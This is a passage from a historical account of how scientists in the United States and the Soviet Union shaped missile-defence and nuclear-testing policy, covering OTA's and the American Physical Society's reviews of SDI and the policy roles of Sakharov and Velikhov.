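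To show that Bethe's contracts influenced his advice, Wilson would need a case in which the advice changed when the contracts did. Bethe's support for continued research suited the contractors, but he could also have supported it in case the Soviets made a breakthrough.

Bernstein also asked why Wilson's account of the episode had changed since his doctoral thesis, *Insiders and outsiders* (Wilson 2014), and whether he had interviewed Garwin, who was generally available until at least mid-2024. Wilson may have changed his mind because he found new documents. Six of the documents cited in his article come from Bethe's papers, which the government has since closed for national security reasons. Bernstein asked Wilson to put his copies online. Without them, other historians can check Wilson's reading of the 1965 report, but they will have trouble checking his account of how Bethe and Garwin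 came to revise the 1968 article, unless copies survive in Garwin's papers or the magazine's files.

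## Technical reviews by Congress's own office and the American Physical Society

In the missile defence hearings of 1969 and 1970, senators heard officials and scientists contradict one another but had no technical staff of their own to check the claims. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to supply analysis that did not come from the executive branch, industry or lobbyists. OTA's most controversial work came in the 1980s, when it reviewed President Reagan's proposal for a new kind of missile defence. The American Physical Society, the main professional association of American physicists, also reviewed the proposal.

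### How OTA worked

A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed OTA. The chairmanship alternated between the House and the Senate, and the director sat on the board without a vote. Warner (1984) described the office's procedures in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critical paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

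A full assessment took one or two years and cost about $500,000. OTA's staff wrote it with help from contractors. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, labour and consumer groups usually met three times to criticise the work, and as many as 100 outside reviewers might also comment. The panel had no veto, and the staff decided which criticisms to accept, but the board had to approve the finished report.

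OTA set out policy options and their likely consequences without recommending one, so board members who disagreed about a policy could still agree to release a report on it. The analysis was never entirely neutral, because someone had to choose the options and assumptions. OTA could also publish some work without the board's approval. The director could spend up to $30,000 on a study without asking the board, and OTA could release the result as a "background paper" without a vote.

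### Ashton Carter's paper

On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly known as Star Wars, became a large research programme with its own Pentagon office. Much of the early interest was in directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and particle beams. In principle they could hit a missile during its boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, when its engines are burning and it still carries all its warheads and decoys.

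OTA hired Ashton Carter, an MIT physicist who had once worked at OTA, to study these weapons. Two members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, one from each party, asked OTA to publish his findings, which it released in April 1984 as a background paper, *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984). Carter had full access to secret studies but thought well-known physics was enough to judge the idea.

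His first example was a chemical laser in orbit, which would burn through a missile's skin. To do that, it has to keep its light concentrated on a small spot. But a beam spreads as it travels, even from a perfect mirror. The radius of the spot is about 1.22 times the wavelength times the distance, divided by the diameter of the mirror. Suppose a 20-megawatt laser has a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres (millionths of a metre) and a 10-metre mirror, and the missile is 2,000 kilometres away:

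- The spot's radius is 1.22 × 0.0000027 × 2,000,000 ÷ 10, or about 0.66 metres.
- Its area is about 1.36 square metres, or 13,600 square centimetres.
- The laser therefore delivers about 1.5 kilowatts to each square centimetre.
- A solid-fuelled missile might withstand 10 kilojoules per square centimetre, which takes about 7 seconds to deliver.

Carter calculated 1.7 seconds for the same laser because he assumed all the light would fall on the bright centre of the spot, which is half as wide as the whole spot. Only about three-fifths of the light would fall there, so the laser would need roughly 3 seconds there.

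The time increases with the square of the spot's width, so doubling the distance raises it from 7 seconds to 27. A beam that spreads twice as much as a perfect one has the same effect. A laser's power therefore meant little without its beam quality, which is how close the beam comes to the ideal.

Carter then worked out how many satellites the defence would need. At 1.7 seconds per missile, with 150 seconds to fire, one laser could destroy about 90 missiles, and 15 lasers could destroy the Soviet Union's 1,400. But because satellites keep moving, only about one in eleven would be in range at any moment, so the United States would need 160. At 7 seconds per missile, it would need nearly 700. Using his own figure, Carter calculated that the Soviet Union could raise the requirement to 960 by shielding and spinning its missiles, or to between 800 and 1,600 by building missiles that burned out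 faster. A laser 100 times brighter would reduce it to between 20 and 30.

He concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". He called the value of more modest defences controversial but did not reject them. People on both sides blurred this distinction. Senator Larry Pressler, who had asked for the paper, cited it as proof that beam weapons offered "little or no hope" of eliminating the nuclear threat, and Warner described it as a verdict on any successful defence using them.

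### The Pentagon's demand for withdrawal

On 4 June 1984 William Taft, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked OTA to withdraw the paper because of its "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". John Gibbons, OTA's director, asked three people to review both the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms: Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the work that led to the laser; William Perry, a former head of Pentagon research; and Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general. They praised the paper and advised Gibbons to keep it in print, which he did.

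Warner objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence, though he gave evidence only for Townes. Perry and Kent had spent much of their careers in defence, so they are hard to dismiss as outsiders. But Carter had thanked Kent in the paper for helping with the research, which made Kent a poor choice for an independent review.

Critics also accused Carter of revealing secrets. He and Peter Sharfman, who ran OTA's security studies, had shown a draft to an Army missile defence official. The official warned them that it contained sensitive material belonging to other offices. According to Warner, they published it without asking those offices for clearance. A Defense Department inquiry found that nobody at the Pentagon was "deliberately culpable". OTA and the Pentagon then began drafting a formal procedure for later reports.

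The paper had cost $29,700, just under the amount for which the director needed the board's approval. That left OTA open to criticism, because journalists and politicians mistook one consultant's analysis for the office's official position, and Gibbons encouraged them by reading long passages of the paper to the Senate committee. For its full assessment of missile defence, OTA appointed an advisory panel under Guyford Stever, who had been science adviser to Nixon and Ford. Its members included Carter and Robert Clem of the Sandia weapons laboratory, according to a copy of the list held by the Federation of American Scientists. Warner complained that opponents of SDI on the panel outnumbered sympathisers by about four to one.

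OTA published that assessment in 1985 and another in 1988, after a long argument with the Pentagon about secrecy. The second looked closely at the software that would have to run a battle nobody could rehearse. OTA judged that the system had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

### The Physical Society's panel

The Physical Society's governing council authorised its own study in November 1983, hoping the panel would have access to secret information. The Pentagon was in favour, and its head of research, Richard DeLauer, wrote that an independent study could help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims", according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*. He evidently expected physicists to help achieve Reagan's goal, while the society wanted to find out whether it was achievable.

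The society convened the panel and funded it entirely from private sources. Its chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Harvard physicist with a Nobel Prize for work on lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who invented the carbon dioxide laser. Of the fifteen members, including the chairmen, nine came from universities. Three worked at Sandia or the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, and one taught at the US Military Academy. A separate committee reviewed the draft for the council. It included Townes, Herbert York, Wolfgang Panofsky and Michael May of Livermore, so it had both well-known critics of missile defence and a senior weapons scientist.

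The panel first met in February 1985. The SDI office gave it secret briefings, and government laboratories and contractors helped. The panel studied only directed-energy weapons and the equipment they would need, leaving out cost, arms control and interceptor rockets. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), a collection of documents about the study, reprints the panel's main conclusions.

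| Weapon | Performance reached | Improvement the panel thought necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride laser | 200 kilowatts, later corrected to more than 1 megawatt | 100 times the power, later corrected to 20 |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | 100,000 times the power |
| Excimer laser, which fires ultraviolet pulses | 10 kilojoules per pulse | 10,000 times the energy |
| Free-electron laser | About 1 megawatt at its peak | An average of 1,000 megawatts, using some untested physics |
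| Neutral particle beam | The right current, at too low a voltage | 100 times the voltage |
| X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion | Demonstrated in principle | Unknown |

The technology still had far to go. At 200 kilowatts, even the idealised laser above, with its perfect beam, would take more than 11 minutes to destroy one missile at 2,000 kilometres, longer than the boost phase lasts. At one megawatt, it would take over two minutes.

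Even with more power, lasers on the ground would have to correct for the way air distorts their beams, using mirrors with more than 10,000 adjustable parts, while experiments had used fewer than 100. Clouds would require five to seven laser sites for each one needed in battle. Mirrors and sensors in orbit would be easier to damage than the missiles they were supposed to stop, and a laser too weak to destroy missiles might still disable satellites. The panel calculated that the Soviet Union could launch half a million warheads and decoys. A boost-phase defence that stopped 80 per cent of the missiles would still leave 100,000 objects for later defences to sort through.

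The panel said there was too little information to tell whether the weapons were possible, and that "a decade or more of intensive research" would be needed just to make an informed decision.

### Security review before release

The panel sent the SDI office a report it considered unclassified on 25 September 1986. In December the office replied that about half of the text was secret. The two sides went through the report paragraph by paragraph just before Christmas, and the panel replaced disputed passages with its own calculations or published references. Members told The Harvard Crimson that the changes were minor (*Classified SDI Report Revised for Publication*).

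The report then went to lawyers and classification officers in the State Department, the Energy Department, the armed services and the Defense Secretary's office. In March Patel received a cut version, which he and his colleagues refused to publish. Further negotiation restored some of the deleted material. Yoo reports in *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report* that several members accused Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's office of delaying the report for political reasons. Another member told Physics Today that the delay occurred because nobody wanted to read 800 pages, and that some SDI staff had pushed hard to get the report out.

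The American Physical Society published its panel's report on 23 April 1987, after a review that took almost seven months and removed some details of how an enemy could defeat the weapons. Those deletions probably weakened the panel's published case against SDI.

### The critics and the panel's reply

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization called the technical chapters objective but the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". It said work had advanced since the panel gathered its information. For example, the free-electron laser had begun operating in visible light, and an ion source for particle beams could now run continuously. It also complained that the panel gave no detailed analysis to support its estimate of a decade.

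Panel member Petras Avizonis of the Air Force Weapons Laboratory agreed with that complaint. He told the Albuquerque Tribune that the ten-year figure was an overgeneralisation and that the panel had not tried to work it out in detail. The figure was therefore the panel's informed guess, although newspapers treated it as the main finding.

In May two weapons-laboratory physicists, Lowell Wood of Livermore and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, told a group of House Republicans that the report contained errors by factors of 10 to 100, all of which made defence look harder. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society who chaired SDI's science advisory committee, appeared with them and compared the report's publication to the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis.

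Physics Today later printed ten of the technical disputes with replies from both sides. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), the panel's chairmen admitted that their summary had understated the power of the best chemical laser. They blamed the SDI office for changing its classification rules during the review. They corrected the shortfall from a factor of 100 to a factor of 20, but added that engineers could not make that laser much more powerful without a different design.

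The largest alleged error concerned excimer lasers. Wood and Canavan said that the panel's own formulas gave a required power of 6 megawatts, not 1,000. They had assumed a spot 10 centimetres in radius on the missile. The chairmen replied that this was the minimum for a valid laboratory test. They said that a beam sent up through the atmosphere and reflected by mirrors in space would make a spot at least 30 centimetres to 1 metre in radius, with at least 10 to 20 times the area. That required at least about 25 megajoules on the target. Since three-quarters of the energy would be lost on the way, the laser had to produce 100 megajoules per pulse, as the report had said. Canavan also divided the work among ten lasers, while the panel assumed that a single laser would have to deal with every missile.

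The chairmen answered convincingly on excimer lasers, but less so on electrical power in space. They had written that particle beams and similar weapons needed about 1,000 megawatts. In the debate they estimated 200 megawatts for a particle beam, with 1,000 as the top of the range, and said they had reworded the passage. They also lowered their estimate of each satellite's routine power needs from 100–700 kilowatts to about 100 kilowatts, twice the figure SDI officials had given them. They still thought satellites would need nuclear reactors, because large solar panels would be easy targets.

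Wood and Canavan suggested that the panel had missed its mistakes because the results matched its intuition that missile defence was very hard. That is plausible, since every figure the panel had to change had been too pessimistic. But the critics also had an interest in the outcome because they worked on these weapons, and they chose favourable distances, spot sizes and targets. The corrections did not affect the panel's central finding. By November the two sides agreed on the basic physics and disagreed mainly about which numbers to put into the equations.

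### The X-ray laser dispute at Livermore

The panel wrote that nobody had shown whether a militarily useful X-ray laser was possible. Scientists at Livermore had been arguing about the same question for more than three years, but the public knew little about the dispute.

An X-ray laser would consist of a nuclear bomb surrounded by thin rods. The explosion would make each rod emit an intense beam of X-rays just before vaporising, and in theory one bomb could attack many missiles. In December 1983 Edward Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that the project was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who led nuclear weapons design at Livermore, thought this was badly wrong, since physicists were still trying to understand the basic effect. He drafted a correction, but Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, would not let him send it.

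A year later Teller told senior officials, including the arms control adviser Paul Nitze, that a far more powerful version might be possible. He suggested that a single device could destroy the whole Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles rose within view. Batzel again stopped Woodruff from sending a written correction. Woodruff resigned from his management post in October 1985 and stayed at the laboratory in a much lower position. The dispute became public two years later. Other physicists found that some instruments used in the early tests had exaggerated the laser's brightness, and the government gave up on the weapon in the early 1990s.

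Woodruff knew more about the project than almost anyone on the Physical Society's panel, but he could correct Teller only through a director whose laboratory depended on government support for such work, while Teller could write to the White House whenever he liked. Wood and Canavan, by contrast, objected publicly to the panel's treatment of the X-ray laser, so other physicists could judge at least the unclassified part of their case. Wood led the Livermore group that had invented the X-ray laser and was Teller's closest ally there, which is a reason to be wary of his complaint that the panel was too pessimistic.

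Secrecy also limits published reviews. The panel could say only that the X-ray laser's potential was uncertain, because the evidence that would have settled the argument was secret.

### Effect on SDI and on the society

The panel's report probably had only a modest effect on SDI's budget. Congress had been cutting the administration's requests since the programme began. The administration had planned to spend $3.8 billion in 1986 and received about a billion less. In the first budget after the report, Congress again gave much less than the administration wanted, but slightly more than the year before. The report gave sceptics in Congress a respected source to cite, but they already had the votes to limit the programme.

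It also mattered less to deployment than the headlines suggested, because by early 1987 the Pentagon hoped to begin with interceptor rockets, which the panel had not studied. Canavan himself wrote that all directed-energy weapons were now a backup to the rockets.

The report's forecast has proved largely accurate. In February 2010 an American aircraft carrying a megawatt-class iodine laser destroyed a short-range missile in its boost phase. Iodine lasers had reached only 5 kilowatts in 1987. But Defense Secretary Robert Gates had already said that a useful weapon would need a laser 20 to 30 times as powerful as the aircraft's, and the Pentagon soon cancelled the project. No country has deployed a directed-energy weapon that can stop long-range missiles.

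The day after the report came out, the society's council adopted its own statement, which damaged the society's reputation for neutrality more than the report did. The council said there should be "no early commitment to the deployment of SDI components" and that an effective defence was likely to be decades away, if it ever came. It described the statement as separate from the study, but the statement opened with the study's findings and then went well beyond them. According to the SDI office, several panel members had not been consulted.

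The council had a right to its opinion, but issuing it at the same meeting made the panel's work easier to attack. Seitz called the council's actions political as well as scientific. Holmes (1987), in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, accused the study of drawing conclusions about all of SDI when it dealt only with directed-energy weapons. That criticism applied more fairly to the council than to the panel. Gwynne, in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, observed that people almost inevitably saw every action connected with such a report as political.

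Teller complained in an interview that the society had refused to publish its critics' arguments alongside the report, and Bloembergen called the accusation unjustified. The later debate in Physics Today gave Canavan equal space, for which he thanked the society, but it appeared seven months after the headlines. Wood and Canavan said the society should have invited technical comments before publication. Doing so could have caught the chemical laser error and removed their best example.

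After the study, SDI's supporters trusted the society somewhat less, but it kept most of its technical authority. Even the SDI office said that the report provided a valuable summary of the main issues and that the office would measure its own progress against the panel's figures.

### The closure of OTA

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994, promising to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself. OTA cost about $22 million a year. The House voted at one point to keep a smaller version of it, but the final budget ended its funding, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

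Supporters of the closure said that OTA was too slow for the legislative calendar and that Congress could get the same advice from universities, the National Academies and its other agencies. Some of OTA's defenders blamed conservative resentment of its work on SDI. A third explanation is that OTA had few protectors. It served committees, and the Democrats who had ordered its reports as committee chairs had just lost those positions.

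An early sign of the resentment came in 1984, when Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican member of OTA's board, warned that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office by taking on such partisan subjects. But the closure came eleven years after Carter's paper, and Republicans had controlled the Senate for more than two of those years without abolishing OTA. The wish for a visible cut better explains the timing. SDI may help explain why so few Republicans objected.

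In 2026 Congress relies mainly on the Government Accountability Office, its auditing agency, for technical advice. The agency set up a science and technology assessment team in 2019. Like OTA, the team sets out policy options in its assessments, but it has no equivalent of OTA's bipartisan board. The Congressional Research Service provides quicker briefings, and Congress can commission longer studies from the National Academies. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

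### The society's later reports

The American Physical Society returned to missile defence in 2003 with a study of boost-phase interceptors. Its panel found that a defence against fast-burning missiles would need a thousand or more interceptors in orbit, for much the same reason that the laser defence Carter studied would have needed so many lasers. Frederick Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois who had helped lead the 2003 study, then chaired a panel on defence against a small North Korean attack.

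In 2022 Lamb's panel judged the existing American system "unreliable and ineffective" even against a few unsophisticated missiles. Isaacs and Hickey (2022), in *The Emperor's New Missile Defense*, welcomed the result on behalf of the Council for a Livable World, which had long campaigned against such systems. They acknowledged that two of the panel's thirteen members, Frank von Hippel and Philip Coyle, had served on the board of the council or its sister organisation. Both knew the subject well, and Coyle had once directed weapons testing at the Pentagon. But the 1987 panel had included people from the laboratories developing the weapons, so it was harder for critics to dismiss as a group of opponents.

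The society published a new report by Lamb's panel in March 2025. Five weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered a missile defence for the whole country, later called Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in space. The panel estimated that it would take about 16,000 space-based interceptors to try to stop ten North Korean solid-fuelled missiles launched in quick succession. Launching satellites has become far cheaper, which supporters of space-based defence can cite in reply, but the 1987 panel had already pointed out that an opponent could use cheaper launches to add to its own forces.

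The administration did not change its plans. In May 2025 Trump announced that he had chosen a design for Golden Dome and put its cost at $175 billion, and in July Congress provided about $25 billion to begin.

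## Soviet weapons scientists in policy, from Sakharov to Velikhov

No scientific society in the Soviet Union could have published a report like the American Physical Society's review of SDI. The Communist Party controlled the press, and the legislature approved whatever the leadership proposed. A Soviet physicist who wanted to change a decision about weapons had to persuade one of a few party leaders, usually in private.

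Some physicists could reach Soviet leaders directly. In 1934 the government stopped Pyotr Kapitza from returning to his laboratory in Cambridge, then gave him one in Moscow with the same expensive British equipment. He also had the rare privilege of writing personal letters to Stalin. Kojevnikov (2013), in *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity*, attributes both the privilege and the mistreatment to the extraordinary importance that Soviet leaders attached to science. In 1945 Kapitza wrote to Stalin to complain about Lavrenty Beria, who ran the atomic bomb project. Kapitza soon left the project, and the next year he lost his institute.

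According to Kojevnikov's *Dialogues about knowledge and power in totalitarian political culture*, records survive of only a few post-war episodes in which Soviet politicians and scientists argued about who had authority over what. Most of these episodes involved physicists.

### Sakharov and nuclear testing

Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet nuclear weapons programme in 1948 and made key contributions to its hydrogen bomb. Like his American counterparts, he justified the work by the danger that only the other side would have the weapon.

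Sakharov began to have doubts because of fallout. A hydrogen bomb releases a huge number of neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that lasts for thousands of years and enters every living thing. In a 1958 paper, Sakharov assumed that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk, so a tiny risk to each person adds up to many deaths over billions of people and hundreds of generations. He estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually claim about 10,000 victims. The paper was also useful to the Soviet government because it implied that the "clean" bomb Teller promoted would still kill people.

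Khrushchev was less receptive when Sakharov's advice went against Soviet plans. In 1961 Sakharov urged him to keep the moratorium on testing. According to *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017), Khrushchev answered that the Soviet Union needed tests to show the United States it could not be intimidated. Sakharov then helped design the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded that October, the most powerful ever tested. In 1962 he tried to stop a test that he thought merely duplicated another. He reached Khrushchev by telephone, but the test went ahead.

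That year Sakharov also took the minister in charge of nuclear weapons a colleague's idea for a test ban that exempted underground tests. He later believed this had helped bring about the 1963 treaty. It may have, but the West had proposed the same kind of treaty in August 1962, so Khrushchev would have known of the option without Sakharov.

### From the 1968 essay to exile

In 1968 Sakharov wrote "Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom", which called for cooperation between East and West and for open debate at home. Readers passed it around in typed copies, one of which was smuggled abroad, and the New York Times published it. More than 18 million copies appeared within about a year. The essay cited Bethe and Garwin's article in Scientific American to show that no defence could stop a massive missile attack, so public criticism of an American weapon had reached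 a Soviet weapons designer.

The government barred Sakharov from secret work, and he took a research post in Moscow. Dissidents asked him to sign their appeals, and he stood outside courtrooms during their trials. His record as a bomb designer protected him for more than a decade while others went to prison. In 1980, after he had denounced the invasion of Afghanistan in an interview, the government exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. He went on long hunger strikes there, partly to get permission for his wife, Elena Bonner, to have heart surgery abroad. The authorities force-fed him, and he suffered three heart attacks. Mikhail Gorbachev let the couple return to Moscow in December 1986.

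### The argument at the Moscow forum

Arms control talks had stalled two months before Sakharov's return. At a summit in Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev had discussed halving their long-range nuclear forces and removing medium-range missiles from Europe. Gorbachev would accept these cuts only as a package with limits on SDI, and Reagan refused those limits.

Sakharov argued against the package at a scientists' forum on disarmament, held in Moscow from 14 to 16 February 1987, and published his speeches in Time as *Of Arms and Reforms*. He called SDI a "Maginot line in space" because an enemy could destroy its satellites or overwhelm it with decoys. Some Soviet experts feared that even a poor defence might stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. Sakharov answered that a retaliatory strike might not be so weak, and that the same countermeasures would help it get through.

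He then considered the best argument for the package. If the Soviet Union cut its missiles first and the United States deployed SDI afterwards, a defence too weak to stop the existing Soviet force might stop the smaller one. Sakharov thought this very unlikely, since SDI would lose popularity once disarmament began and Congress would probably block it. If the United States deployed it anyway, the Soviet Union could halt its cuts, build mobile missiles and attack the satellites, at about the same cost as continuing the arms race. Dropping the package would therefore, at worst, leave the Soviet Union little worse off than keeping it, which was certain to prolong the arms race.

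Pravda, the party newspaper, reported Sakharov's criticism of SDI but not his objection to the package. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was among those who argued at length against some of Sakharov's ideas. Sakharov had expected the government to use his appearance for propaganda, but after years of enforced silence he thought a public speech was worth it.

### Whether the speech changed Soviet policy

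The timing makes it plausible that Sakharov's speech had some influence. In the first week of February, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, was still telling American visitors that the arms agreements had to form a package, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). On 26 February the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, decided to negotiate separately on medium-range missiles. Gorbachev wrote later that year that the forum where Sakharov spoke had greatly impressed him and that he had discussed its results with the Politburo. That December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated about 2,700 missiles.

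Gorbachev's own account is weak evidence, however, because he was writing for the public and a concession looked better if eminent thinkers had inspired it. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, find that the internal documents suggest other people inspired it. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a passionate memorandum in favour of untying the package. Yakovlev reasoned mainly from American politics that Gorbachev had to sign a separate treaty soon if he wanted any large agreement while Reagan was in office. Gorbachev had also suggested in March 1986, when Sakharov was still in exile, that his colleagues should stop being so afraid of SDI.

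The decision also gave Sakharov only part of what he had asked for. He wanted to separate SDI from cuts in long-range missiles too, but the Soviet Union kept that link until 1989, as Westwick (2008) points out in *The strategic offense initiative?*. Westwick calls the story of Sakharov's decisive speech "mythology". He attributes the continued Soviet resistance partly to a fear that orbiting lasers could attack targets on the ground, which he says Sakharov did not address. But Sakharov did briefly discuss space weapons aimed at the ground, and dismissed them as weak and easy to destroy.

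Gorbachev also had access to Sakharov's private views. On 11 February Jeremy Stone, president of the Federation of American Scientists, and von Hippel, its chairman, visited Sakharov's flat. Stone suggested that Sakharov urge Gorbachev to ignore SDI, and Sakharov said he had been thinking along the same lines. The KGB recorded the conversation, and the Bukovsky Archive, a collection of Soviet documents, lists the note forwarding a transcript to Gorbachev. Someone underlined parts of the transcript, but the underlined passages that von Hippel describes concern each side's warheads and missiles and an invitation for Sakharov to visit the United States, not the package. On this evidence, Gorbachev was probably already considering the decision, and Sakharov probably made it easier to defend, especially abroad.

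### Pugwash and the Committee of Soviet Scientists

Velikhov came to arms control through the Academy and its foreign contacts. Since 1957 scientists from both blocs had met privately at the Pugwash conferences, which Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, helped found. In the 1960s a smaller Soviet–American group met alongside these conferences, led by Mikhail Millionshchikov and the American biochemist Paul Doty. Von Hippel recalls in Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History* that the Soviet members at first said defence was good and offence was bad. The Americans slowly persuaded them that missile defences would be counterproductive.

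Millionshchikov was one of Velikhov's mentors. Velikhov worked on nuclear fusion, a field in which the two countries had shared results since the 1950s because nobody expected it to make money soon. He spoke good English and had travelled widely. (He met the Federation's delegation at the Moscow airport in a Princeton tie.)

After Reagan announced SDI in 1983, Velikhov organised the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace, Against the Nuclear Threat, with another fusion physicist, Roald Sagdeev, as his deputy. The committee wrote an open letter reminding Western scientists of the arguments that had led to the ABM Treaty and asking whether they had changed their minds. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it had not, and its leaders flew to Moscow that November. When the foreign minister's son arrived at a meeting with television cameras, Stone worried that the hosts might be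 exploiting the Americans, so he had von Hippel ask Velikhov to send the cameras away.

Velikhov also chaired a secret commission on beam weapons for the body that ran the Soviet arms industry. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reports its main conclusion, that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. The industry went ahead anyway, and in July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes that combined many existing projects with new ones. One was for defences on the ground and the other for weapons in space.

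*Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World* (Velikhov, 1989) credits Soviet scientists with more influence. Its summary states that they persuaded the leadership to play down missile defence in the 1970s and 1980s. The decisions of 1985 count against this claim, at least for that time. The claim fits 1987 better, because Gorbachev had by then accepted that countermeasures would cost about a tenth as much as SDI. Savranskaya and Blanton give Velikhov and Sagdeev some of the credit for that change, though they think the trust that grew out of the summits may have mattered more.

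### The seismic stations near Semipalatinsk

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, and one of its objections was that the Soviet Union might be carrying out small tests in secret. At a conference in Copenhagen that autumn, Velikhov suggested that scientists could check for secret tests without waiting for their governments.

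Von Hippel looked for an American group willing to try. Three groups came to Moscow in May 1986, but only the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental organisation, could go ahead. In July its seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with about 25 tons of equipment. They worked with a Soviet institute to set up stations about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk.

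Gorbachev had not yet cleared the project with the Politburo, where hardliners disliked it. By Velikhov's account, Gorbachev told him at the end of the discussion that the project might have to stop, and Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The only sources for this story are Velikhov, whom it flatters, and his friend von Hippel, but it is consistent with how quickly the Americans moved.

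To show how sensitive the stations were, the scientists had ten tons of chemical explosive set off underground at the test site, and the instruments detected it. That is 0.01 kilotons, one five-hundredth of the 5-kiloton threshold that the Geneva experts proposed in 1958. The new stations had an easier task, however, because they were close to a known site, while the Geneva network had to cover a continent. The scientists also knew the explosion was coming, so they did not have to distinguish a secret test from a mining blast or an earthquake. A country could still have hidden a larger test by setting it off in a cavity. If the cavity weakened the signal by a factor of 70, as the Sterling test suggested, a 0.7-kiloton explosion would have produced roughly the same signal as those ten tons.

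The political result was more important. Khrushchev had refused to allow more than three inspections a year, but Soviet officials had now let foreigners run instruments near their main test site. That made it harder to argue that the Soviet Union would never permit effective monitoring.

The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the agreed limit of 150 kilotons for nuclear tests. Seismologists replied that rock near the Soviet site carries seismic waves better than rock in Nevada, so a tremor of the same size meant a smaller explosion there. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists place instruments in a hole within tens of metres of a test. The results settled the dispute, and the Senate then ratified the treaty that set the limit.

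### The Black Sea experiment

In July 1989 Velikhov and the NRDC also arranged a test of ways to tell whether a ship carries nuclear weapons. Nuclear and conventional cruise missiles can look identical, and the US Navy did not want inspectors on its ships. Near Yalta, American and Soviet physicists boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, whose crew had left one nuclear-armed missile in its launch tube.

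Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 give off gamma rays at characteristic energies. The Americans held a portable germanium detector against the tube and detected both. They concluded that the detector could probably have identified the materials from about four metres away, without revealing details of the warhead's design. A Soviet helicopter carrying a neutron detector detected the warhead from tens of metres away.

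The experiment showed that inspectors could detect an unshielded warhead when they knew where it was, but not that they could find one that a crew had deliberately hidden behind shielding. The Navy still objected after the measurements, and when the two countries signed a treaty on long-range weapons in 1991, they dealt with these missiles in separate declarations, without inspections.

### Evangelista's thesis

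In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista offered an explanation for why Soviet scientists so often failed and then achieved so much in a few years. He argued that a centralised state gives outsiders few ways in, but can adopt their ideas quickly once they persuade the leader. In the United States, a scientist can approach many agencies and legislators, but many of them can also block the idea. In *Unarmed forces* (1999), Evangelista extended the study back to Khrushchev and concluded that foreign scientists and activists sometimes played a crucial role by supplying information and ideas to a closed society.

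Sakharov could speak to Khrushchev in person, so he had already got past the barrier that the thesis emphasises. He failed to stop the tests because Khrushchev wanted them. Khrushchev's government did move fast once he accepted a limited test ban in 1963, but there is little evidence that scientists had changed his mind.

Policy changed slowly under Leonid Brezhnev, which fits the thesis poorly. Soviet scientists were discussing missile defence with Americans by the mid-1960s, but the ABM Treaty was not signed until 1972. Brezhnev's government could also act without consulting independent experts. A senior party official later said that three party secretaries and the defence minister made the decision on the SS-20, a medium-range missile, without expert advice but under heavy pressure from the missile designers. Centralisation helped those who already had access to the leadership, usually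 the arms industry.

The thesis fits Gorbachev best. The seismic station project was running about two months after the invitation, and the Politburo untied the package within two weeks of the forum. Even so, according to Westwick, Gorbachev had to build a coalition for each decision until he had replaced the leaders of the Defence Ministry in 1987 and reshaped the Politburo in 1988. In April 1987, he kept Akhromeyev out of the meeting where he agreed to give up the Oka, a new short-range missile, and it took months of pressure to make the military comply.

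All three men led the same kind of state, so its structure cannot explain why only one of them was so open to these scientists. Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* attributes much of the difference to Gorbachev himself, a party secretary from a farming region who came to nuclear questions late and had a reform programme to protect. Evangelista's account explains how quickly a willing leader could act, but scientists still had to wait for such a leader.

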